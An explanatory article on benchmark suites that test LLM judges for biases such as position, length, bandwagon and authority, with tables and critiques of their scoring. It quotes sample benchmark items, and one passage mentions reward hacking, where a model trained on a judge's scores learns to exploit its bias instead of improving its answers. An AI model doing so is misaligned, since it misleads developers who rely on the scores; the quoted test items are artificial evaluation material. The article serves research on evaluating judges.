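# Benchmarks that measure the cognitive biases of LLM judges

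## What an LLM judge does and how a bias test works

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, that compares or scores answers to a question. The answers mostly come from other language models. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures work badly on open-ended questions. BLEU and ROUGE, for example, count the words an answer shares with a reference text, but a request for a travel blog post has no single reference text. However, a judge's verdict can also depend on features unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first or whether one contains an invented citation. Since 2023, several research groups have built benchmark suites that classify these tendencies as biases and measure each one. CoBBLEr, an early suite, covers six biases, and CALM, which followed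 in 2024, covers twelve.

### Two judging tasks and their uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two tasks that bias benchmarks later adopted. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. In scoring (called "single answer grading" in the paper), it reads one answer and gives it a number. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) prints a typical prompt for each task. In the scoring prompt, the judge rates summaries of a news article from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on four dimensions. In the pairwise prompt, it reads an article with two summaries and must reply only "Summary 0" or "Summary 1" to indicate which is better. Some pairwise prompts also allow a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats both tasks as cases of one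 function that takes *n* candidate answers and returns a result. Scoring is the case where *n* = 1, pairwise comparison is *n* = 2, and a larger *n* means judging a whole list.

In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring needs only one request per answer, but according to Zheng and colleagues it may miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. *Justice or Prejudice* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CALM, adds that a judge without a reference answer has little to base a score on, so its scores are easy to sway. The paper therefore tests most of its biases with pairwise comparison, as do most of the other suites.

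*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative judges, which write out their verdict, from discriminative judges, which developers train to return only a numerical score for an answer. Reward models, which supply the training signal for chat assistants, are discriminative. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, a reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. The model never sees the two answers together, so a test that swaps their order cannot apply to it.

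One of the two uses of these verdicts is to rank models on leaderboards. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 grades a model's reply to each of the 160 turns out of 10, and the average is the model's score. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. A judge that favors long answers would rank long-winded models higher on such leaderboards.

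Developers also use LLM judges to train chat models with reinforcement learning. The judge's score serves as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to exploit the judge's bias instead of improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking. Bias does more harm here than on a leaderboard because it ends up in the trained model's behaviour.

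The argument for using LLM judges anyway is that they often agree with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts matched each other in 81%. Those figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the two answers swapped places. With both included, and self-contradictions counted as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Agreement at these rates doesn't rule out bias, because a judge can agree with people on most questions and still be swayed by the same irrelevant feature whenever it appears.

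### A term from psychology

Psychologists use "cognitive bias" to mean a systematic error in a predictable direction. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out the standard account in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People rely on mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which take little effort and usually work but go wrong in regular ways. In the paper's opening example, people judge sharply outlined objects to be near and blurred ones to be far, so they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air. Unlike random errors, these errors do not cancel out over many trials.

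Calling something an error requires a standard of correctness, which can be disputed. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review of the field, recounts one such dispute, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that Kahneman and Tversky had drawn their standard too narrowly from probability theory. Test suites for LLM judges also need a standard, and their designers set it by definition. In Zhou and colleagues' formal version, a verdict should depend only on how well each answer does the task. A judge is biased if its verdicts change systematically when some other attribute of the answers or their context varies while the answers' quality stays fixed. The designer decides which attributes are irrelevant, which is easier for a claim that a majority favors an answer than for a citation. Because a real citation is a reason to trust an answer, the suites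 use invented ones.

Several names for judge biases come from psychology, and some have changed meaning. Zheng and colleagues took "self-enhancement bias" from research on social cognition to describe judges that favour their own answers. In psychology, "compassion fade" means that empathy shrinks as the number of identifiable victims grows. The CoBBLEr paper, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), uses the term to mean that verdicts change when the prompt gives the real names of the competing models instead of aliases such as "System Star".

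The names of the biases are best read as labels for patterns in verdicts. Ye and colleagues speculate that judges' reactions to emotional wording resemble the human habit of letting feelings influence judgment, but the share of changed verdicts they report would be the same whether or not this is true. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated CALM's tests on newer models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased*, and state that their results describe how a judge's output changes with its input, "not why".

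### The test that most suites share

Most suites measure a bias by changing one thing in the prompt and asking the judge again. Ye and colleagues introduced a notation for this procedure that later work has kept. A judge *J* receives a prompt *P* = (*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂), which contains an instruction *I*, a question *Q* and two answers, and returns a verdict *y* = *J*(*P*), the answer it prefers. A perturbation *g* then changes the instruction or one of the answers, and the cue is whatever *g* adds or alters. The judge receives the perturbed prompt and returns a second verdict, *ŷ*. The cue has no bearing on quality, so *ŷ* should equal *y*. If the two differ, the verdict has flipped.

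Suppose the question is which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. The first answer, *R*₁, correctly gives 3.8. The second, *R*₂, gives 3.11, a common mistake that comes from reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. The instruction tells the judge to compare the answers of "Assistant A" (*R*₁) and "Assistant B" (*R*₂) on criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, and the judge picks A. The tester then appends one sentence to the instruction: "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question". In the notation, the new verdict is *ŷ* = *J*(*g*(*I*), *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂). Only the instruction has changed, so if the judge now picks B, the claimed majority is probably the cause. The tester deliberately has the majority favor the wrong answer, because following the majority produces a visible error only when the majority is wrong.

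Four outcomes are possible, and how they count depends on whether the test has a record of the better answer.

| First verdict | Verdict with the cue | Judge compared with itself | Judge compared with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 3.8 | no flip | right both times |
| 3.8 | 3.11 | flip | right, then wrong |
| 3.11 | 3.8 | flip | wrong, then right |
| 3.11 | 3.11 | no flip | wrong both times |

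CALM scores most of its biases by comparing the judge's verdicts with and without a biasing cue. This needs no label for the better answer, so large tests are easier to run and a mistaken label cannot distort the result. But a judge that wrongly picks 3.11 as the larger number both times scores as perfectly robust. Zhou and colleagues object that such a score cannot separate bias from errors caused by missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Their own suite, JudgeBiasBench, uses only items that the judge got right without the cue and measures how many it gets wrong once the cue is added, which requires a trustworthy label for every item.

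A single flip proves little under either method, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and a judge may change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo did so on about 14 of 100 items from one of their datasets, with no cue in the prompt. A suite therefore has to count flips over many items and distinguish the cue's effect from this random variation.

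### Where the cue goes

Testers put some cues in the answer itself, by padding it with empty sentences, attaching a fake book reference or rewriting it in an angry tone. The wording of these edits depends on what the answer says, so suites have another language model write them. CALM uses GPT-4-Turbo, and JudgeBiasBench uses Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ye and colleagues require an edit to change the answer noticeably without affecting its correctness, and to keep its meaning as far as possible. These requirements are in tension. An angry rewrite of a clear explanation may also be less clear, so a judge that then prefers the other answer may be judging correctly rather than showing bias.

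Other cues appear in the instruction or elsewhere around the answers, such as a claim about what 90% of people think or an irrelevant remark like CoBBLEr's "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples". The tester adds the same template sentence to every item and leaves both answers unchanged, so a drop in answer quality can't explain a flip. These tests are therefore cleaner than tests that alter the answers, but they are further from ordinary use, since few real prompts contain such cues, while long, emotional or citation-laden answers are common. The position test belongs to neither group because the tester swaps the two answers and adds no text.

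### Preference pairs

Building thousands of such prompts requires questions that already have a better and a worse answer. Many come from preference data, which developers collect to train chat models. Each record holds a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, uses these pairs to make a model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. Ye and colleagues drew 439 items from five public DPO datasets, with topics from programming to role play. Zhou and colleagues sampled theirs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection in which human annotators marked the preferred answer.

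Real requests give a test suite more variety than invented ones, but the answer labelled "chosen" in a preference pair isn't necessarily better. Lukassen and colleagues caution that some rejected answers in CALM's pairs may be as good as the chosen ones, and their accuracy figures are consistent with this. Before any cue was added, five LLM judges from 2026 picked the chosen answer in 72 to 80% of these pairs. The same judges picked the better answer in 94 to 98% of cases on CALM's other main set, which consists of maths and science questions for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote one clear answer and one muddled one. Either the answers in the preference pairs are closer in quality or many of the labels are doubtful, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which.

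### Three effects before the first suite

Zheng and colleagues described three of these biases in June 2023, before anyone had assembled a suite. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 23.8% and chose whichever answer came first in 75%. When they renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, so part of what looked like a preference for the first position was a preference for the label "Assistant A". They note that the test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. As a remedy, they asked in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

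One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the rephrased copy was placed before the original list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the longer answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

The paper left open whether the third effect, a judge's preference for its own answers, exists. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. A controlled experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which the paper described as difficult.

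## CoBBLEr and its six biases

In September 2023, three months after Zheng and colleagues described their three effects, Koo and colleagues released the first version of CoBBLEr, the Cognitive Bias Benchmark for LLMs as Evaluators. It tests for those three effects and three more biases in models that judge one another's answers. The version published in August 2024 scores 16 judges, from GPT-4 down to models with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Nearly all of these judges date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe that generation.

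### From 50 questions to 5,250 pairs

The benchmark starts with 50 questions that already have a human answer. Half come from ELI5, a collection of threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with the highest-voted reply as the reference answer. The other half come from StrategyQA, a part of the BIG-bench collection. Its questions, such as "Is basil safe from Hypervitaminosis D?", take several steps of reasoning to answer.

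Each model answers all 50 questions, and the same models then act as judges. Fifteen models form 105 pairs per question, or 5,250 pairs for the full set. Each judge evaluates each pair twice, so one bias test takes 10,500 prompts per judge. Llama 2 was added late and judged the pairs of all 16 models. Four of the biases need their own set of prompts. The other two, self-preference and length preference, are measured from the verdicts in the order test.

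The prompt contains the question, the reference and the two answers, labelled "System Star" and "System Square". The judge must choose the more coherent answer, considering the reference and the question, and reply in the form "System _ is better". It cannot declare a tie. When Koo and colleagues allowed ties in a side experiment, GPT-4 declared one in 1% of cases, but Vicuna did so in 99% and Alpaca in 95%, which left almost no preferences to measure for those two models.

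### The random threshold

Suppose a judge sees a pair of answers in both orders and tosses a coin for each verdict. It is equally likely to pick the first-placed answer twice, the last-placed answer twice, answer A twice or answer B twice, so each outcome has a probability of ¼. Koo and colleagues ran such a random chooser on their pairs and got 0.24 for the first place and 0.25 for the last. These figures are the order test's random thresholds, and a judge that scores above either one counts as biased.

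The threshold distinguishes a pattern from guessing, but an ideal judge would pick the better answer in both orders and score 0 for both places. A judge that favours the first place only when two answers are close could score under 0.24 and still be biased. The design also never repeats a prompt unchanged, and the judges ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their wording fairly random. Such random variation raises the first-place and last-place scores alike, so the gap between them is better evidence of a position preference than either score alone.

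### Four implicit biases

Koo and colleagues call a bias implicit if it appears under the ordinary prompt, with no information beyond the instruction and the answers.

Order bias is another name for position bias. A pair counts as biased if the judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders, or whichever comes last in both.

For compassion fade, the tester computes the same two order scores again with real names, such as "Model Alpaca" and "Model Vicuna", in the prompt. The random threshold is of little use here because a judge that ignores names should score about the same as it did with aliases. The evidence for bias is instead the difference between the two sets of scores, which makes the measure rather indirect. A judge that always chose the more famous model would choose the same answer in both orders and score 0, the same as a judge that ignored the names and had no position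 bias. Koo and colleagues also concede that random names may have a similar effect, in which case the effect would have little to do with recognizing the models.

Egocentric bias is a judge's preference for its own answer. The benchmark measures it once with aliases and once with real names. With aliases, the judge isn't told which answer it wrote, so a preference can only come from the text itself. The threshold is again 0.24, which implies that a pair counts only if the judge picks its own answer in both orders.

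Salience bias is a tendency to favor answers based on their length. The score is the share of verdicts that favor the answer with more tokens, the word fragments a model reads. A random chooser would pick the longer answer half the time, so the threshold is 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 prefers shorter answers.

CoBBLEr does not count a pair towards self-preference or length preference if the judge showed order bias on it. This rule is meant to separate the biases, but it also caps the self-preference score. Baize, a 7-billion-parameter model, picked the last-placed answer in both orders in 95% of pairs, so only about 5% of its pairs could count towards either preference. Its self-preference score of 0.02 is therefore no evidence that it judged its own answers fairly.

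### Two induced biases

Testing for an induced bias requires adding text to the prompt. For the bandwagon effect, CoBBLEr inserts the sentence "85% of people believe that System Star is better" after the two answers. For attentional bias, or distraction, it inserts one of four irrelevant remarks about one of the systems: that it likes apples and oranges, can do a 60-second handstand, plays a lot of soccer and basketball, or has been around Europe twice.

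According to the first version of the paper, Koo and colleagues prompt the judge twice for each pair. The sentence favours or mentions one answer in the first prompt and the other in the second. A judge that follows the sentence both times has changed its verdict to match it. A judge choosing at random would follow it both times in a quarter of pairs, so the threshold for the score is 0.25.

The paper misleadingly describes 0.25 as the expected score for an unbiased judge. A judge that ignores the bandwagon sentence and consistently prefers one response will match the sentence once and contradict it once, so it scores 0. Scores between 0 and 0.25 can come from either guessing on close pairs or a real but weak effect. CALM later used almost the same sentence but compared verdicts with and without it, so its bandwagon scores are on a different scale.

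### Scores of the 2023 judges

The table shows the share of biased verdicts for four judges. Lower is better in every row except length, though the doubts about the thresholds make this less certain.

| Measure | Random | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Vicuna 13B | Baize 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place in both orders, aliases | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Last place in both orders, aliases | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
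| First place in both orders, real names | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Last place in both orders, real names | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Own answer, aliases | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Own answer, real names | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Longer answer | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Bandwagon | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Distraction | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

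The bandwagon effect is the largest and most common bias. Ten of the 16 judges, including ChatGPT, followed the invented majority in more than 70% of pairs, but GPT-4 never did. Distraction was more uneven, swaying Vicuna, Alpaca and OpenAssistant in about 80% of pairs and ChatGPT in only 6%. Since ChatGPT almost always ignored the distracting remark about apples and oranges, its bandwagon score can't come from a habit of picking whichever system the prompt mentions last.

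Koo and colleagues changed the statistic in CoBBLEr's bandwagon test so that 0% of people preferred the named system. ChatGPT's score fell from 0.86 to 0, as it should if the judge uses the number, but Vicuna's only fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Vicuna was apparently reacting to the mention of a system, whatever the sentence claimed about it. Alpaca and InstructGPT also stayed above 0.5. CoBBLEr's bandwagon effect therefore covers at least two behaviours, only one of which resembles following a crowd.

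With aliases, 13 of the 16 judges exceeded one of the two thresholds for position bias. Larger models were not reliably better. Across three sizes of Llama 2, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first position both times fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.47 as size increased, but the largest of three Vicuna models did worst, at 0.95. GPT-4 stayed below both thresholds, though it favoured the first position almost three times as often as the last.

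GPT-4 contradicted itself in 23% of pairs when the models had aliases and in 79% when they had their real names, far more than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A preference for particular models can't explain this increase, because it would make the verdicts more consistent. GPT-4's measured self-preference also fell from 0.78 to 0.06 with real names. Koo and colleagues suggest that the increase in position bias may account for this drop, since a judge that contradicts itself in 79% of pairs has few left in which it can choose its own answer twice.

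The paper's abstract summarizes these results as judges showing bias in about 40% of comparisons. That average has no clear baseline, because the random chooser scores about 0.25 on most measures and 0.5 on length.

### People on the same tests

For comparison, Koo and colleagues gave four of the tests to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They left out the tests for real names and self-preference, which make little sense for people who wrote none of the answers. Three workers judged each of 750 pairs per bias. The workers followed the invented majority in 47% of cases (Vicuna 81%) and the irrelevant remark in 35% (Vicuna 78%). They picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 20% of pairs (Vicuna 32%) and the longer answer in 52% of cases (Vicuna 53%).

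The paper concludes that most language models are more biased than people. This is fair for the bandwagon effect, where 11 of the 16 judges scored above the human figure of 0.47, but not for distraction, where nine scored below the human figure of 0.35 and seven of those nine returned a valid verdict more than 90% of the time. The human figures are also noisy. According to Koo and colleagues, the workers picked the first-placed answer in both orders in 20% of pairs and the last-placed answer in both orders in 18%, so they contradicted themselves in 38% of pairs, more often than GPT-4 did with aliases. Some workers may have been guessing, which by itself pushes the bandwagon and distraction scores towards 0.25.

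A separate study measured how well judges agree with people about which answers are good. Six workers ranked the answers of 13 models to each of the 50 questions from best to worst. A judge's ranking came from counting how many pairwise comparisons each model had won. Koo and colleagues compared the rankings by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives most weight to the top of the list:

RBO(*H*, *L*) = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d*−1) × |*H*₁…*d* ∩ *L*₁…*d*| / *d*, summed over *d* = 1 to 13

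Here *H* is the human ranking and *L* is the judge's ranking. For each depth *d*, the last factor is the share of models that the two rankings' top *d* have in common. The parameter *p* sets how quickly the weights shrink with depth. At the paper's value of 0.8, the top five places carry about 86% of the weight.

One question in the first version of the paper asks whether people in Korea under Japanese rule watched a lot of *Iron Chef*. GPT-4 as judge ranked GPT-4, WizardLM, ChatGPT, Baize and Cohere highest, in that order, while the workers' combined ranking began with GPT-4, Vicuna, Cohere, ChatGPT and WizardLM. The proportion of models the two lists share is 1/1 at depth one, 1/2 at depth two, 1/3 at depth three, 2/4 at depth four and 4/5 at depth five. The lists agree on most of the top five but not on their order, which lowers their RBO score.

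The average RBO was 0.44 between judges and workers, and 0.54 among the workers. The paper calls the first figure "44% average agreement", but RBO is not a percentage of matching verdicts. By the formula above, two random rankings of 13 models would average about 0.31. The workers therefore agreed only moderately with one another, and the judges' agreement with them was roughly halfway between that level and chance.

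The comparison also depends on how Koo and colleagues used the human rankings. In the first version of the paper, they merged the six workers' rankings into one before comparing it with the judges'. The judges' agreement with the merged ranking was 0.496, slightly higher than the workers' agreement with one another, which was 0.478. Merging averages out individual workers' quirks, which makes the human ranking easier to match. The published version uses the fairer method of comparing each judge with each worker separately. With that method, the judges agreed with the workers less than the workers agreed with one another.

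### Self-preference, length and real quality

GPT-4 chose its own answers in 78% of pairs, but it was also probably the best writer among the 16 models, so a fair judge would often have chosen its answers too. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer two replies.

CoBBLEr's first reply is that several judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT in particular, prefer their own answers from the same pool, and they cannot all be right. This argument is weaker than it seems, because each model's answers are compared with those of 14 others, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT contradict each other only when their answers are compared with each other. If they were the two best models, an unbiased judge would favour GPT-4 in all 14 comparisons and ChatGPT in 13, so scores of 0.78 and 0.58 are compatible with no self-preference.

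The second reply rests on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference, based on the numerical representations a language model assigns to the words of each. All 16 models' answers scored between about 0.81 and 0.86 against the references, and the paper infers that the answers are nearly equal in quality. But raw BERTScores always fall in a narrow range. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, recommends rescaling a raw score *R* to (*R* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences.

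*RECOM* (2026), a study of automatic measures on Reddit questions, shows how much this matters. Models' answers scored between 0.853 and 0.866, while answers matched at random with the wrong questions scored 0.842. With 0.842 as *b*, the rescaled scores run from about 0.07 to 0.15, so the highest is about twice the lowest. The baseline for CoBBLEr's answers may differ, although half of its questions also come from Reddit. Resemblance to a reference is also a poor test of correctness, because an explanation that ends in "no" can share most of its words with one that ends in "yes". The check therefore does not establish that the models wrote equally good answers, which most readers who had used both GPT-4 and Baize would have doubted.

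Later studies of self-preference control for answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts the combined score that several strong models give the same answer, to isolate how much the judge overrates it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether, on questions a judge got wrong, it favours its own answer more than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. CoBBLEr's measure is closest to the own-answer win rate in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. That rate does not account for how other judges rate the same answer, and in the medical study it diverged from the measures that do.

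Length has the same problem, because stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better. Koo and colleagues split the length scores by whether the answers came from large or small models, and describe the differences as small. But GPT-4 preferred the longer answer in 71% of cases when the answers came from large models and in 46% when they came from small ones. A fixed preference for length would not reverse between groups. More likely, longer answers tended to be better in one group but not in the other, which suggests that the overall figure of 0.56 is weak evidence of bias.

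### Invalid answers

Several of the weaker models often failed to name a winner, and some repeated the prompt or continued the answers they were supposed to judge. Koo and colleagues discard such replies, so these models' scores are based only on the remaining ones. LLaMA, the 65-billion-parameter predecessor of Llama 2, gave a valid verdict for 22% of prompts in the order test and only 3% in the bandwagon test. Its bandwagon score is 0.0, the same as GPT-4's, but GPT-4 gave a valid verdict 99% of the time. OLMo and Koala averaged 25% valid verdicts.

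The first version of the paper describes CoBBLEr as a leaderboard on which the judge with the lowest share of biased verdicts is the least biased. DollyV2, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 0.0 on every measure, which Koo and colleagues attribute to its low rate of valid answers. The published version drops DollyV2 and includes a table of valid-answer rates for the other models. Scores for LLaMA, Llama 2, Koala and OLMo are best disregarded, because nothing suggests that the few prompts they answered validly were typical.

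The distraction test treats invalid answers differently, because its definition also counts a judge as distracted if its rate of valid answers drops significantly. MPT, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave valid answers to 82% of prompts in the order test but only 32% when the irrelevant remarks were added. Its distraction score of 0.52 does not include that drop.

### Two remedies: SoPro and AwaRe

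In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) later used CoBBLEr to test whether one extra sentence in the prompt can reduce a judge's biases. They took two sentences from research on crowd workers. SoPro (social projection) tells the judge to answer as it believes most people would. AwaRe (awareness reminder) names the bias: "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." They tested both on the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared them with an older method, which asks the judge to give reasons.

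Sumita and colleagues' tests differ from the original in a few ways. The invented majority varies between 60 and 90%, and the judges run at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. A new self-preference test attaches the label "(You)" to one alias and then to the other, and counts the pairs in which the judge follows the label. This measures how the judge responds to a claim of authorship, so the quality of its own answers no longer affects the result. The researchers treat 0 as the ideal score for every bias except compassion fade (for length they subtract 0.5 first). For compassion fade, the ideal is to match the order scores obtained with aliases.

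The remedies made a clear difference only to the bandwagon effect:

| Added instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.214 |
| Give reasons | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| SoPro | 0.955 | 0.255 |
| AwaRe | 0.260 | 0.142 |

AwaRe halved the effect in GPT-3.5 and cut it by a third in GPT-4. SoPro made it much worse in GPT-3.5. This is because SoPro prompts the judge for the majority's view, and the prompt then includes a sentence about what the majority believes. A judge that repeats that view is following instructions, so the score of 0.955 is hardly a failure of judgment.

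Position bias barely changed under any of the instructions. AwaRe brought GPT-4's length score close to zero, from 0.031 to −0.011, but raised GPT-3.5's from 0.096 to 0.119. The "(You)" label had little influence to begin with, at 0.076 for GPT-3.5 and 0.025 for GPT-4. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges giving scores in a different task raised them for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, regardless of who had made the selections.

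In the distraction test, GPT-3.5 almost never followed the irrelevant remark, but 29% of its replies broke the required format. Sumita and colleagues first read this as a sign of distraction. When they then accepted any reply that made clear which answer was better, every reply was valid, and the distraction score rose only from 0.001 to 0.004. So the remark hardly swayed the verdicts, and AwaRe's benefit here was better compliance with the format, with valid replies rising from 71% to 87%.

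GPT-4's uncorrected score on the bandwagon test rose from 0.0 in CoBBLEr to 0.214 here, while the score of OpenAI's cheaper model fell from 0.86 to 0.524. The studies used different model versions, temperatures and claimed percentages, and the published figures don't show which of these caused the changes. A bandwagon score evidently applies only to one version of a model under one prompt, so the original result doesn't support the general conclusion that GPT-4 resists the bandwagon effect.

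AwaRe is limited because the user must know which bias to name. The experiment also has no labels for the better answer, so it cannot show whether a warned judge became more accurate or only more consistent. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested the same idea on three newer judges, mostly with items that have a known right answer. A warning improved results for 13 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, most of all for fake citations, and slightly worsened them for seven.

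## Early tests with flawed and embellished answers

CoBBLEr puts its misleading sentences outside the answers and doesn't record which answer in each pair is better. In 2024, two projects put the misleading feature inside the answer. One compared LLM judges with human judges, and the other created a small set of items, each with a known right answer.

### Fallacy oversight, authority bias and beauty bias

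The first project is *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) by Chen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues credit this paper and a study by Stureborg and colleagues from the same year as the sources of three biases that later benchmark suites included.

Fallacy oversight is a failure to notice a flaw in an answer, though the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) limits the term to overlooking logical fallacies. The same survey defines authority bias as a tendency to be swayed by references to books, websites or famous people. Gu and colleagues describe beauty bias as a preference for visually appealing text, such as text with emojis, whether or not its content is valid.

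Two later test items by Yin and colleagues illustrate such embellishments. In one, the question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is a plain "nothing in particular", while the wrong one cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die. In the other, a correct sum in plain text is paired with a wrong solution in professional formatting.

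Fallacy oversight differs from the other two biases because a fallacy makes an answer worse and should change the judge's verdict, while a fake reference or an emoji should not. Lukassen and colleagues count a changed verdict as the correct reaction when they repeat CALM's version of the test. A judge that misses the fallacy may lack the knowledge to see it, which Zhou and colleagues would call an error rather than a bias.

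According to Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Chen and colleagues' comparison of human and LLM judges showed that judges can overlook misinformation and be swayed by authority cues and formatting. CoBBLEr had earlier tested crowd workers with an invented majority opinion and irrelevant remarks, but not with altered answers. The human comparison matters because a fake reference may sway both humans and LLMs, so an LLM judge can agree with its human raters and be wrong for the same reason.

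### The six biases of EvalBiasBench

The second project, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), started from the mistakes six judges made on existing benchmarks. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, and two models trained specifically to judge, Prometheus 2 and Auto-J. The researchers read the wrong verdicts, guessed which feature of the bad answer had caused each error, and tested the judges on more examples with that feature. They accepted a guess as a bias if the judges consistently did worse on those examples.

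Six biases passed this test, and they make up EvalBiasBench. Each of its 80 items has a question, a good answer and a bad answer. The bad answer contains a serious error and the feature that judges tend to like.

| Bias | Items | What attracts the judge | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | a longer answer | The user wants a story with the words "sailors" and "boat". The long story uses neither. |
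| Concreteness | 14 | citations, numbers, technical terms | Asked if exercise is good for mental health, it cites a 2019 study and claims that exercise can even cure the symptoms. |
| Empty reference | 13 | content about material the user never supplied | The user writes only "explain like im 5". The answer describes research on prostate cancer. |
| Content continuation | 12 | text that carries on the user's passage | The user wants a summary of a story's opening. The answer is the next scene. |
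| Nested instruction | 12 | a reply to a question inside the passage | The user wants "What is the capital of Spain?" in French. The answer is "Madrid". |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | a well-known fact or saying | The user wants a new ending for "The early bird catches". The answer is "the worm". |

The first two examples are benchmark items. The third comes from the project's code repository, NCSOFT's *OffsetBias*, and the last three are invented. Concreteness bias includes authority bias but is broader, because a number or technical term can also make an answer look well founded.

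The story about the sailors fooled GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and all three specialized judges whose replies the paper prints. Two of the specialized judges also gave false reasons, so judges that explain their choices evidently don't always check their explanations against the text. Prometheus 2 wrote that both stories contained the required words, and Auto-J praised the long one for using them effectively.

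Park and colleagues also suspected three other biases. Judges seemed to prefer a friendly but wrong reply ("Sure! Here's the sorted list") to a curt correct one. They also seemed to prefer a wrong answer that repeated more of the question's words. The third suspected bias was a preference for bullet points, which is close to beauty bias. Most judges did no worse on further examples with these features, so the researchers dropped all three.

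The result for bullet points does not quite contradict Chen and colleagues' finding on formatting. Bullet points are plainer than emojis, and a feature may influence a judge's choice between two sound answers without making it prefer an answer that contains a serious error. EvalBiasBench would detect the feature's effect only if it were strong enough to make the judge prefer the flawed answer.

### Writing and checking the items

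The researchers took some items from the examples that had confirmed the six biases and wrote others from scratch. They edited or discarded items until all five researchers agreed that anyone could objectively tell the right answer from the wrong one and that the wrong one contained the intended feature. This rule is demanding, but the people applying it already knew which answer was supposed to win. Outsiders who didn't know would have been a better check, particularly for items like the one about exercise, where the bad answer's fault is an exaggerated claim about a study that the judge can't look up.

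They also tried to keep length from affecting their tests of the other five biases. One of their own judges began to lose accuracy on an existing benchmark when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. In the items that didn't test length bias, they therefore edited the answers so that neither was twice as long as the other. They based this limit on a single judge, and another might react to smaller differences.

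Several items were included because certain judges had failed on similar ones, so those judges score lower than they would on a random sample. This can't fully explain the low scores, because PandaLM, a specialized judge that wasn't used to find the biases, scored lowest of all.

### Accuracy of generative judges and reward models

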